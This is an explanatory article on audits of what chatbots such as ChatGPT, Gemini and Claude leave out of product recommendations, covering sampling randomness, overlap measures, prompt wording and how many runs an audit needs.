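# Empirical audits of what large language models leave out of product and option recommendations

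## What does it mean for a chatbot to leave an option out?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude recommend products, restaurants and homes, usually as a short list of names. An omission is the absence of a suitable option from such a list, whatever the cause. Researchers measure omissions by asking chatbots questions, often many times, and comparing the answers with a separate record of the available options. Most of these audits date from 2026. Many come from companies that sell services to brands, which is a reason to examine each audit's methods closely.

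*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) opens with a renter in New York who has $2,800 a month to spend and needs one bedroom and a commute of no more than forty-five minutes. The renter describes this to a chatbot and gets back five addresses. All five may well be fine. But if the same inventory also held a cheaper flat with a shorter commute, the renter couldn't tell from the reply and would pay the difference in rent every month for a year. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) describes a similar problem for a diner who asks where to eat in Bali and gets three to eight names out of a market of thousands, "with no page two".

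### How a model arrives at five names

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To write an answer, the software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and further training pushes it towards responses that count as good answers to a prompt.

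When somebody asks for a hiking jacket, the model writes "Patagonia" because that is a likely continuation of the question, not because it has looked up hiking jackets. It may name a different brand if asked again.

With search off, a chatbot answers from memory. With search on, the software can first send queries to a search engine and give the resulting pages to the model, which then writes its answer. It sends few queries. Among the real user prompts that *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) analyses, 20 that triggered a search in ChatGPT produced 42 queries, about two each. If an option appears on none of the pages retrieved, the model can recommend it only from memory. Some audits test chatbots with search on and others with search off, and a search-off result may not hold for a chatbot that searches.

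Older ways of presenting choices start from an existing list. A shop stocks its shelves from a catalogue, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and a retail site's recommender ranks the retailer's own stock. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, point out that a model working from memory has no such list. They call its output a "generated set" and compare it with the consideration set of consumer research, the handful of brands a shopper weighs up before choosing. People keep that handful small because recalling and evaluating options takes effort. Shoppers ordinarily do much of the recalling themselves. If a chatbot does it instead, a brand it omits drops out before the shopper can consider or reject it.

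For shopping, the contrast between a chatbot and a catalogue is weaker than it was, because ChatGPT also draws on product feeds, which are structured data on prices and descriptions from stores and data providers. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* reports tracking data from the company Profound, in which the share of ChatGPT's shopping recommendations that came through feeds rose from 8% to 62% on a single day in July 2026. A feed is a kind of catalogue, but shoppers and most auditors cannot inspect it.

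### Missing once, missing always, and missing although better

Someone who complains that a chatbot "left out" a jacket brand could mean any of three things. People often confuse them, and each needs its own comparison.

The weakest complaint is that the brand was absent from one answer. Since the model draws its words by chance, the obvious check is a rerun: put the identical question to the same system again and see whether the brand turns up. (A run, in what follows, means putting one question to one system once and collecting one answer.) Auditors usually express the agreement between two lists as a Jaccard overlap, the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items on either:

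J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the products that chatbots recommend. Two lists of five with three names in common contain seven distinct names, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, even though they share 60% of their items. With four names in common the figure is 4/6, or 0.67, and with one it is 1/9, or 0.11. The measure ignores order. It also penalises differences in length, so a list of three contained entirely in a list of six scores only 0.5. The score also depends on whether someone counts "iPhone 17 Pro" and "Apple iPhone 17 Pro" as the same product.

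A different complaint is that the brand never appears, however often anyone asks. Reruns alone cannot reveal this, because two lists can have an overlap of 1 and both omit the same brand. An auditor needs an option set, which is a full list of what the chatbot could have recommended that does not depend on its answers, and enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models for a hiking jacket 40 times each, with search off and up to five brands allowed per answer. L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op, all large American outdoor brands, appeared in none of the 240 lists.

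A brand that never appears in answers to that question may still appear when the question is worded differently. The same team wrote 20 descriptions of plausible jacket buyers, such as a teacher who takes students on field trips and wants something tough and affordable, and sent each description to every model twice. L.L.Bean's recommendation probability, the share of runs in which it appears among the first five names, rose from zero to 5.4%. When the prompts borrowed wording from L.L.Bean's own marketing, it reached 88.5%. For Craftsman drills, the probability rose from zero to 35.4% with buyer descriptions and 81.3% with marketing wording. Ordinary shoppers don't write like marketers, so the results from marketing wording are weak evidence of what people see, but they do rule out the simplest explanation for the zeros, that the models had no information about these brands.

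The complaint that matters most to the person asking is that the missing option was better than the ones on the list. Neither reruns nor an option set can settle that. L.L.Bean's absence might be reasonable if its jackets suit the request less well. The auditor has to compare the missing option with the recommended one on features that both have. Lo does this for flats by testing for strict dominance. A recommended flat is strictly dominated if another one on offer is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms. This test avoids having to decide how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth, but it only covers the features in the data. The cheaper flat may be smaller or noisier, so dominance suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one.

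How often a chatbot leaves an option out does not show whether the omission hurts the user. A restaurant that no run names may be bad, in which case diners lose nothing by not hearing of it. A flat that appears in half the runs may be better than everything listed in the other half, and a renter who gets one of those other lists still loses out.

An omission alone does not show intent. A name may be missing because of thin coverage in the training text, a search that returned the wrong pages, an unlucky draw, or a company that favours its partners, and the list looks the same in every case. When feeds took over in Profound's data, 450 of the 687 stores and brands it was following lost at least a third of their visibility in ChatGPT's shopping results within days, while 67 gained as much. That could have happened without anyone wanting a particular store to disappear. OpenAI states in its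 help pages, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, that ChatGPT selects product results independently and that they are not ads. An audit of recommendations can neither confirm nor refute this, so evidence about motive would have to come from somewhere else. The question matters because OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note.

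### What auditors compare the answers with

To measure what a chatbot leaves out, an auditor needs a list of options that doesn't come from the chatbot's own answers. Suppose twenty makers sell hiking jackets and a chatbot recommends only nine of them over hundreds of runs. The invisibility rate, the share of the option set that no run ever recommends, is 55%. If the auditor instead builds the list from the chatbot's answers, it contains only those nine makers, and the rate is necessarily zero because the chatbot recommended each of them at least once.

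Auditors therefore bring a list from elsewhere, usually one of four kinds. The first is a curated catalogue of prominent brands. Pitenin describes two audits that used one, by Jack and colleagues with 533 brands and by Żatuchin with 50. The second is a list of competitors in a single product category. Malthouse and colleagues built theirs from market shares and BrandZ, a set of brand-strength data from the research firm Kantar, then added brands that had come up in trial runs with the models. Adding these brands probably makes the share of never-recommended brands look somewhat smaller, because models had already named them, but it doesn't hide any omissions, because it removes nothing from the list. The third is a census, such as Pitenin's of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. The fourth is a candidate pool, a fixed list of options that the auditor puts in the prompt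 and the model must choose from. Lo used pools of 120 real New York listings.

| Comparison list | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Curated brand catalogue (Jack and colleagues; Żatuchin) | Which well-known brands appear more often than others | What share of the real market never appears |
| Independent competitor list (Malthouse and colleagues) | Which established rivals in a category never come up | Anything about small makers that the outside sources also miss |
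| Complete census (Pitenin) | What share of a bounded market never appears | Whether the missing options would have suited the person better |
| Fixed candidate pool (Lo) | Whether the model passes over a better option that is in front of it | Whether that option would have reached the model in ordinary use |

The top two rows are hard to separate, because a big enough catalogue of one category would amount to a competitor list. The bottom two are clearly different. Lo argues that a chatbot product is a pipeline that interprets the request, retrieves material, ranks it and writes the answer. When such a product omits a cheap flat, an outsider cannot tell whether it failed to retrieve the flat or ranked it too low to include. A candidate pool isolates the ranking by removing retrieval, but this makes the test less realistic. Baig and colleagues, whose hotel experiment Pitenin discusses, also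 randomise the hotels' ratings, prices and other attributes. This gives the cleanest evidence on what sways a model's choice, but by design it cannot show whether the model would consider a real hotel in the first place.

### How much rides on the list

Shopping is a small part of what people do with chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, dating from May 2024 to mid-2025, into 24 categories. The "purchasable products" category made up 2.1% of the messages. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a *Marketing Science* article, cites this figure. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if that share held that month, more than 50 million a day were about purchasable products.

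Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* reports a newer, higher figure from SparkToro, a seller of audience research software, which analyzed 41,961 conversations between January and October 2026. Of these, 4.9% came from people who planned to buy and were still looking at options, and roughly another 2% concerned a specific product or brand. The difference from the earlier 2% figure doesn't show growth, because the panel is American and opt-in, the analysts removed its heaviest users, and "purchase intent" is a different category from "purchasable products". In OpenAI's own data, the wider group of information-seeking messages, which includes product questions, rose more slowly, from 16.7% in July 2024 to 20.2% in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. For studying omissions, the 4.9% is probably the most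 relevant figure, because a missing option could still change what those people choose.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) found that people were more likely to search for a brand in the week after a chatbot recommended it. The study used a panel whose members let a company record both their browsing and their chatbot conversations. It looked at cases where a chatbot recommended a brand to somebody who had not searched for it, visited its site or viewed it at a retailer in the past week. Over the next seven days, 7.2% of these people searched for the brand by name, compared with 2.9% of the same people in comparable weeks that began 14, 21 and 28 days earlier, a rise of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 5.5). Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 points.

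Within the same answer, searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.4 points, while searches for rival brands that the answer did not name rose by 0.6. The comparison holds the person, the day and the urge to shop constant, so a general burst of activity cannot explain the gap. Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand named first, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for those further down, so being named at all seems to matter more than being named first.

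There are good reasons not to rely on the exact size of the reported effect. The study is observational, and someone already starting to favor Garmin may phrase the question in a way that leads the chatbot to mention it. The study doesn't record purchases. Its authors work at Scrunch AI, which uses the same data in analyses for its customers, and they don't disclose the size of the panel because they consider it commercially sensitive.

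Their follow-up has the same limits but measures visits to individual products. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, tracked visits to twenty large online retailers and found that visits to the named product's page within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers, so about 98 in 100 answers led to no such visit. When people did open a product page at the store that day, 44% of the time they viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% when the researchers substituted a similar answer that somebody else had received. About 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign of the chatbot's link, many of them because the shopper went through a search engine. Counting clicks on links will therefore miss most of the influence, which matters when interpreting the finding in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* that ChatGPT links accounted for less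 than 0.2% of traffic to 973 shopping sites.

Some shoppers also look beyond the chatbot's list. After a chatbot recommended a store or a product sold there, shoppers looked at two or more products in 31% of their visits to that store, compared with 26% of their other visits. Browsing therefore makes up for some omissions, at least when the store the chatbot named also stocks the option it left out.

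## How much does the list change when the same question is asked again?

*Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* (Vikati and Ong, 2025) describes a shopper who asks ChatGPT for the best travel credit card with no fee. ChatGPT first recommended Bank of America's Travel Rewards card. When asked the identical question a few hours later, it recommended Chase's Freedom Unlimited, and later still Bilt's Mastercard. Someone who asked only once would have seen one of these cards, with no sign that ChatGPT might also recommend the other two.

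### Where the variation comes from

The probabilities from which the software draws each word start out as scores, which the model gives to every possible next word. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software converts them with this formula:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Raising it gives unlikely words a better chance of being drawn.

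In an invented example, a model is answering a question about chef's knives, and at temperature 1 its next word is Wüsthof with probability 50%, Victorinox 30%, Mac 15% and Shun 5%. At temperature 0.5 those probabilities become 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%, and at temperature 2 they become 38%, 29%, 21% and 12%. Shun's chance of coming up varies more than tenfold, although the model's underlying scores for the four brands stay the same.

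Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which throws out the least likely words before the draw. The software ranks the words by probability and keeps the smallest group V at the top of the ranking whose total reaches a threshold p. It then rescales what is left:

P′(i) = P(i) / Σ_{j∈V} P(j) for words in V, and 0 for all others

With p = 0.9 and the T = 1 figures, the first three brands total 95%, so they stay and Shun's probability drops to zero. This cutoff matters more for omissions than temperature does, because it completely rules out an unlikely name at that point in the text. Shun could still appear later in the list, where the probabilities are different.

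Each name the model adds depends partly on the names already on the list, so a different early pick can change several later ones. For example, a list that starts with Wüsthof, a German knife maker, may continue with another German brand, while one that starts with Mac, a Japanese maker, may continue with another Japanese brand.

With search on, the model may also retrieve different pages each time. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical prompts within a single day and compared the websites retrieved. The average Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and its settings. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) found that the cited sources changed substantially between samples taken ten minutes apart. Sometimes a system doesn't search at all and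 answers from training data, as it did with the Chase card in Vikati and Ong's example.

Differences in search explain only part of the variation between answers. The best evidence comes from *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), an academic study that put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. It sent each question to each engine 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 answers in July 2026. It measured agreement between lists with rank-biased overlap, which takes account of order, gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical lists. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question averaged 0.73. When both answers also came from the same search query and cited the same websites, the average was still only 0.82. Outsiders can see only part of what a system retrieves, so search could account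 for some of the remaining gap.

A developer can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring word every time. The answers can still differ, even though this should make them identical. Jack and colleagues cite Atil and colleagues, who found such differences in commercial models, and Yuan and colleagues, who traced the remaining differences to rounding.

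Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000. Adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on what else they are processing. This usually makes no difference, but when two brands have almost equal scores, it can decide which comes first, and the model generates the rest of the list based on that choice.

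Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research company SparkToro, argues in *Never Ask an AI Tool How It Came Up with That Answer* (2025) that asking the chatbot why it chose those names won't explain the choice. The model has no record of its calculations, so it generates the explanation the same way it generated the list, by predicting likely words.

### Twelve questions and 2,961 answers

Fishkin also ran the best-known study of how much the lists vary, with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. In November and December 2025, 600 volunteers put 12 fixed questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The topics included chef's knives, headphones, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. On Google, they used the AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, or the more chatbot-like AI Mode if no Overview appeared. They pasted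 the answers into a form, and SparkToro's staff merged different names for the same thing by hand. This gave 2,961 answers, or 60 to 100 per question on each platform.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google each returned the same set of brands less than once in 100 runs, and the same brands in the same order less than once in 1,000. Claude repeated a set slightly more often but was less likely to repeat the order. The lists ranged from two or three names to more than ten.

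In SparkToro's webinar *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin says you would have to ask Google's AI Mode 124 times to get the same list twice. That number is probably too high. If any two answers have a 1 in 124 chance of matching, then a repeat is more likely than not among just 20 answers, because they contain 190 pairs.

How often each brand appeared was much steadier. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers, and the marketing agency SmartSites appeared in 85 of 95 Google answers. The three most frequent names for each question appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's, but the rates differed widely between questions. The leading men's fashion account on Instagram, for example, appeared in fewer than half of the answers. Rank was less steady than frequency, and City of Hope came first in only about a third of the answers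 that named it. Fishkin concludes that brands should track how often they appear and ignore their rank.

More options create more randomness, Danny Goodwin writes in Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Together, the three systems named nine of the 11 Volvo dealerships in Greater Los Angeles. When asked about science fiction, they named more than 200 novels.

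Some of this steadiness comes from averaging, since an average over a hundred answers always varies less than a single answer does. Comparing the shares from two batches of answers is more informative. Fishkin says that batches run at different hours and on different days looked similar. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) tests this more formally by splitting repeated draws into two groups and comparing the shares of fifty brands, and it finds a correlation of 0.998. This is good evidence that the broad order of brands is stable, but a correlation across brands ranging from household names to obscure ones can stay very high while individual shares move by a few points.

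The volunteers used their own accounts with their usual settings, which the researchers wanted because it reflects real use. The answers they got could therefore differ because of location, saved preferences or subscription tier as well as chance. The 1-in-100 figure comes from different people typing the same words, so one person asking twice might see more agreement.

Gumshoe benefits from the conclusion that frequency is worth tracking, because it sells that service. Fishkin disclosed this, and says he started out expecting tracking to be pointless. He also says that SparkToro has no stake in the matter, but in the same webinar he demonstrates a SparkToro feature, launched the night before, that suggests prompts to track. The finding that lists rarely repeat is easier to believe because it goes against the interests of companies that sell tracking.

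### How most names can stay while the list never repeats

About a week after SparkToro's report, Mike Sonders published a follow-up in the newsletter Visible. Search Engine Land republished it as *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility*, which identifies Sonders as the founder of Contender, a company that sells AI search data to marketers. He put 12 questions about business software to the free version of ChatGPT, 100 times each. He stayed logged out and used a different internet address for every run, so saved preferences can't explain differences between the answers, but location could.

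ChatGPT named about 10 brands per answer, but 44 different brands per question over the 100 runs, and as many as 95 for one question. Only about five brands per question appeared in at least 80% of the answers. For accounting software, these were familiar names such as QuickBooks, Xero and Sage. In crowded categories, 72% of the brands ChatGPT named appeared in fewer than 20% of the answers.

Sonders also added a job and a purpose to half the questions, for example asking for accounting software for a head of finance who cares about accurate reporting. He expected this to narrow the set of brands, but the number fell only from about 46 to 42. He suspects that ChatGPT has too little information about most of the brands to be more selective.

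These averages can explain why a list almost never repeats exactly even though much of it stays the same. Suppose, as a simplification, that five brands appear in every answer and that ChatGPT picks the other five at random from the remaining 39. Two answers then share the five regulars plus, on average, 0.6 of the others, so more than half of the names recur and the Jaccard overlap is about 0.4. But there are 575,757 ways to choose five brands from 39, so the chance that two answers contain the same ten brands is 1 in 575,757, even ignoring order.

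Some occasional brands appear much more often than others, so real lists repeat more often than they would if each of those brands were equally likely. Even so, a single substitution at the bottom of a list rules out an exact match, while overlap still counts the names that agree. Someone could therefore use the same answers to make chatbots look erratic by quoting the exact-match rate, or dependable by quoting the overlap.

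Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, who don't report selling anything to brands, found an average overlap of 0.60 between repeated answers from the same engine. For two lists of equal length, that means three quarters of the names recur. The first name differed in 32% of pairs. In about four in ten of those pairs, both first names appeared on both lists, but in a different order.

Only 40 of their 200 questions were about products, and some of the others had fairly definite answers, so 0.60 may be too high for shopping questions. Topic alone made little difference, but objective questions scored about 0.2 higher on rank-biased overlap than subjective ones, and "what's the best" is a highly subjective question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.178 for products in repeated ChatGPT answers, though any cases where they counted two spellings of one product as two products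 would make this figure too low.

### Changing the words and keeping the question

When SparkToro asked people to write their own request for headphones for a family member who travels a lot, almost no two of the 142 prompts looked alike. If wording affects the list, the brands shown to two people with the same need could differ more than those shown to one person repeating the same prompt.

Jack and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the API with search on. For the baseline, they ran 50 commercial prompts 30 times in each of four combinations of model and reasoning effort. In a separate experiment, they wrote about five variants of each of about 20 prompts and ran every variant 20 times in each of three of those combinations. Each experiment came to about 6,000 runs. Two other language models read the answers, and a brand counted as recommended only if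 both marked it as recommended.

Some variants changed only the wording, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM", or "what are the best CRMs?" to "recommend a CRM". (CRM, or customer relationship management, is software that sales teams use to keep track of clients.) Others changed the request, for example from "CRM" to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people", or from the UK to Germany. The last column below shows the share of names that two lists of equal length would have in common, calculated from each overlap J as 2J / (1 + J).

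| What differs between the two answers | Jaccard overlap | Names in common |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, same model and settings) | 0.50–0.61 | 67–76% |
| The model (same prompt, OpenAI against Anthropic) | 0.33 | 50% |
| Cosmetic wording | 0.288 | 45% |
| A narrower or different request | 0.135 | 24% |

(For the reruns, the paper gives a turnover of 33–38% of names. By its own formula this should be 24–33%.)

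Jack and colleagues count both of the bottom rows as brittleness, but only the cosmetic figure is evidence of a fault. A startup with 30 employees should get different software recommendations than a bank, and a German buyer may need different vendors than a British one. Goodwin reports the same pattern in SparkToro's headphone answers, where questions about gaming or podcasting brought up different brands.

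The key result is 0.288, with a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.361, all well below 0.50. Taken at face value, this result means that replacing "best" with "top" can change the list more than switching from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's.

This may exaggerate the effect, because Jaccard overlap penalises differences in list length. A model may answer "Recommend a CRM" with one name and "compare top CRMs" with several. If the first answer is only HubSpot and the second is HubSpot and four rivals, their overlap is just 0.2. The paper pools these changes of sentence form with synonym swaps, so its results can't show how much swapping "best" for "top" changes the list by itself.

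The second problem is that the baseline and the rewordings use different sets of prompts, and some prompts give more stable answers than others. In the Kaiserslautern data, differences between individual prompts account for about two thirds of the variation in stability. If the 20 reworded prompts happened to be unstable ones, their overlap would have been low even without any rewording. Each variant ran 20 times, so calculating a rerun baseline for those same prompts would fix this. I think the most likely result is a real effect smaller than the headline gap, but this is only a guess.

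Raising the reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer before it answers, did little to make the lists more consistent. Going from low to high moved the rerun overlap from 0.50 to 0.54 for the OpenAI model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for Anthropic's. Jack and colleagues put the part due to effort itself between −0.015 and +0.005. For reworded prompts, they give a bound of 0.05 in either direction, but only for the OpenAI model, because they skipped high-effort Sonnet to save money. They suggest, plausibly, that extra thinking makes answers to a maths problem converge because there is one right answer, and "best CRM" doesn't have one.

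SparkToro drew nearly the opposite conclusion about wording in *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* (2026). Gumshoe ran the 142 headphone prompts through several models, and Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. SparkToro takes this as a sign that models are generally good at recognising what people mean.

The two results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them, because four brands can dominate the totals while any two shoppers see rather different lists. Suppose each answer names six headphone brands, the four leaders each appear in two thirds of answers, and 20 other brands share the remaining places equally. Two answers then have on average 2.3 names in common, and the overlap is about 0.24, slightly below the figure that Jack and colleagues call brittle.

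Headphones were also an easy case. When SparkToro repeated the exercise with people looking for a design agency for a friend's coffee shop, the leading names appeared far less often. Pooling 142 wordings hides the effect of any one of them. That is fine for a company measuring its average exposure, but it doesn't help a shopper who types only one wording.

### Is it bad that the list keeps changing?

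Fishkin's example of harm is someone who asks a chatbot where a friend just diagnosed with cancer should go for treatment. They get what he calls "a somewhat randomized list" of hospitals, with no criteria attached, and a different list if they ask again.

Goodwin says the variation is how these systems work and not a flaw. That describes them accurately but is a weak defence, since a system can work as designed and still serve people badly. A better defence uses Sonders's numbers. If ChatGPT gave everyone the same ten brands, the other 34 would get no customers from that question, however good they were. Varying the list gives them some exposure. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also point out that answers may vary because several options are valid, and that a consistent answer can still be wrong.

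This defence works when the options are about equally good. If a dozen chef's knives would suit a home cook, the cook loses nothing by seeing a different five each time, and more knife makers get a sale. The defence fails when one option is clearly better for the person asking. Showing the best flat to other renters doesn't help the renter who missed it.

A renter can reduce the chance of missing a flat by asking again. If the flat appears in 60% of answers and the answers are independent, three requests cut the chance of missing it from 40% to about 6%. Fishkin advises asking ten times before trusting a list, but none of these studies measured how many people repeat their questions. Repetition also shows only how often a name comes up, which is not a measure of quality. City of Hope appeared in 69 of 71 answers, but that doesn't show that its patients do better.

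Options also appear at very unequal rates. Most brands in Sonders's crowded categories appeared in fewer than one answer in five, and random variation doesn't help an option that has no chance of being selected. Two of the Volvo dealers in Los Angeles never came up, and neither did L.L.Bean in answers to Malthouse and colleagues' basic hiking jacket question. Variation caused by wording is even harder to defend as a fair rotation. If "top CRM" reliably favours certain vendors, a buyer who always writes "top" will keep getting those vendors and miss the rest, however often they ask.

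For ordinary purchases, then, a list that changes by chance seems better than one that always leaves out the same good options. For a hospital or a home, where people may act on a single answer and the differences can be large, the variation is a real problem. But forcing the system to repeat itself wouldn't solve it. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Perplexity gave the same three every time and never mentioned Kambala, a buffalo race that ChatGPT and Gemini put first in every answer.

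## How many runs show that an option is excluded and not merely unlucky?

Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain jacket brand in 2% of its answers. An auditor who asks once will almost certainly miss it. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

where p is the brand's true rate. For 100 runs that is 0.98^100, or about 13%. More than one audit in eight of that size would therefore list the brand as never recommended, although the chatbot does recommend it.

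An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to find how often a brand could appear in answers and still be missing from every run. After 30 runs without the brand, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 9.5%, or nearly one answer in ten, because a brand with that rate has a 5% chance of never appearing in 30 runs ((1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05). A good approximation of this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

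| True rate | Chance of no appearance in 30 runs | In 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 2,995 |

No number of runs brings the limit down to zero, so "never recommended" always means "not in this many runs of these prompts".

The more options an audit covers, the more it will miss by chance. If 100 brands each had a true rate of 2%, an audit of 100 runs would miss about 13 of them, so too few runs inflate the invisibility rate. Pitenin describes the invisibility rates in the Bali audit as floors, because any venue missing from the census was almost surely never recommended either. But the limited number of runs biases the rates upward, since extra runs can only shorten the list of venues that were never recommended.

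The prompts matter as much as the number of runs. L.L.Bean appeared in none of the 240 hiking jacket lists that Malthouse and colleagues collected, which puts its average rate across the six models below about 1.2%. For any one model, with 40 runs, the limit is 7.2%. These limits apply only to the one short request for a hiking jacket used in those runs, so they are consistent with L.L.Bean's 5.4% rate when the prompts described a buyer.

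A very large audit can have the same weakness. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the specialist and regional brands in its catalogue never appeared in about 37,000 runs. Those runs used 215 prompts across 19 sectors, about 11 per sector. A regional payroll company could reasonably appear only in answers to prompts about its own sector, so the evidence of its absence comes from a small number of prompts, each run many times.

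### Measuring how often and how high

Malthouse and colleagues use two measures for a brand that does appear. One is its recommendation probability, written BRP@k, where k is how many names from the top of each list count. The other, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), also takes account of position. A run scores 1 if the brand comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if it is absent, and MRR is the average score:

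MRR = (1/n) × Σ 1/r_j

Here r_j is the brand's rank in run j, and an absence counts as zero. These five invented lists show how it works for Makita drills:

| Run | Names in order | Makita's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeWalt, Makita, Bosch, Ryobi, Milwaukee | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Makita, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Bosch, Ryobi | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | DeWalt, Milwaukee, Bosch, Ryobi, Hilti | absent | 0 |
| 4 | Milwaukee, DeWalt, Bosch, Makita, Ryobi | 4 | 0.25 |
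| 5 | DeWalt, Bosch, Milwaukee, Ryobi, Hilti | absent | 0 |

Makita appears in three of five lists, so its BRP@5 is 60%. It is in the top three only twice, so its BRP@3 is 40%. Its MRR is 1.75/5, or 0.35.

In the real experiment, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi all had a BRP@5 of 100% for the basic drill question, and only MRR separated them. But MRR can mislead about omissions. A brand that comes first in one of five lists and is missing from the other four scores 0.2, the same as a brand that comes fifth in all five, even though most shoppers would never see the first brand.

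Dividing MRR by BRP gives the brand's average reciprocal rank in the runs where it appeared. With buyer descriptions, Craftsman's MRR of 0.108 and BRP@5 of 35.4% give 0.31, or roughly third place. L.L.Bean's MRR of 0.025 and BRP@5 of 5.4% give 0.46, or roughly second. L.L.Bean appeared far less often than Craftsman but tended to rank higher when it did.

Five runs are too few to estimate either measure well. For Makita's 60%, a standard 95% interval runs from 23% to 88%. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day, because the standard error of a brand's rate (the typical size of its chance error) falls below 10 percentage points there. This looks too optimistic. The standard error of a rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a brand in half the answers is 19 points after seven runs. It is lower for brands that nearly always or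 nearly never appear, which may bring the average down, but there is also a sign of a flaw in the calculation. Their margin of error shrinks by 23% between the seventh run and the eighth, when one more independent run should shrink it by about 6%. A drop of 23% is what results from drawing runs without replacement from a pool of ten and treating those ten as the truth. The error then reaches zero at ten runs whatever the data. (One of the three, Schulte, is affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence.)

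### Why more reruns stop helping

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, splits the variation in chatbot answers into parts:

total variance = sampling + wording + model + time + interactions

Sampling is the random variation between answers when the same model gets the same prompt twice. Wording covers differences between prompts that ask for the same thing, and model covers differences between models, such as GPT and Gemini. Time includes new model versions and unannounced changes by the provider. Interactions are combined effects, such as a wording that matters for one model but not for another.

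Rerunning a prompt averages out only the randomness in sampling. Every run shares whatever is peculiar to that prompt, so a thousand runs give a very precise result for that one prompt but little information about the market.

The average over W wordings with n runs each has a variance of

σ²_wording / W + σ²_sampling / (W × n)

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. Suppose a brand appears in 30% of answers on average, but its rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an auditor uses all 200 runs on one wording, the standard error for the brand's average rate is 20 points. It falls to 5 points with 20 wordings run ten times each, and to 3 points with 200 wordings run once each. Treating 200 runs of one wording as independent also gives 3 points, which understates the standard error by a factor of six.

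How much of the variation in answers comes from sampling, and how much from the prompt, depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about new uses for plastic bottles and attributed between 11% and 34% of the variance to sampling. For shopping, rewording a prompt seems to change the list more than rerunning the same prompt, so Jack and colleagues object to trackers that follow a single prompt and present the result as a brand's share of the whole category.

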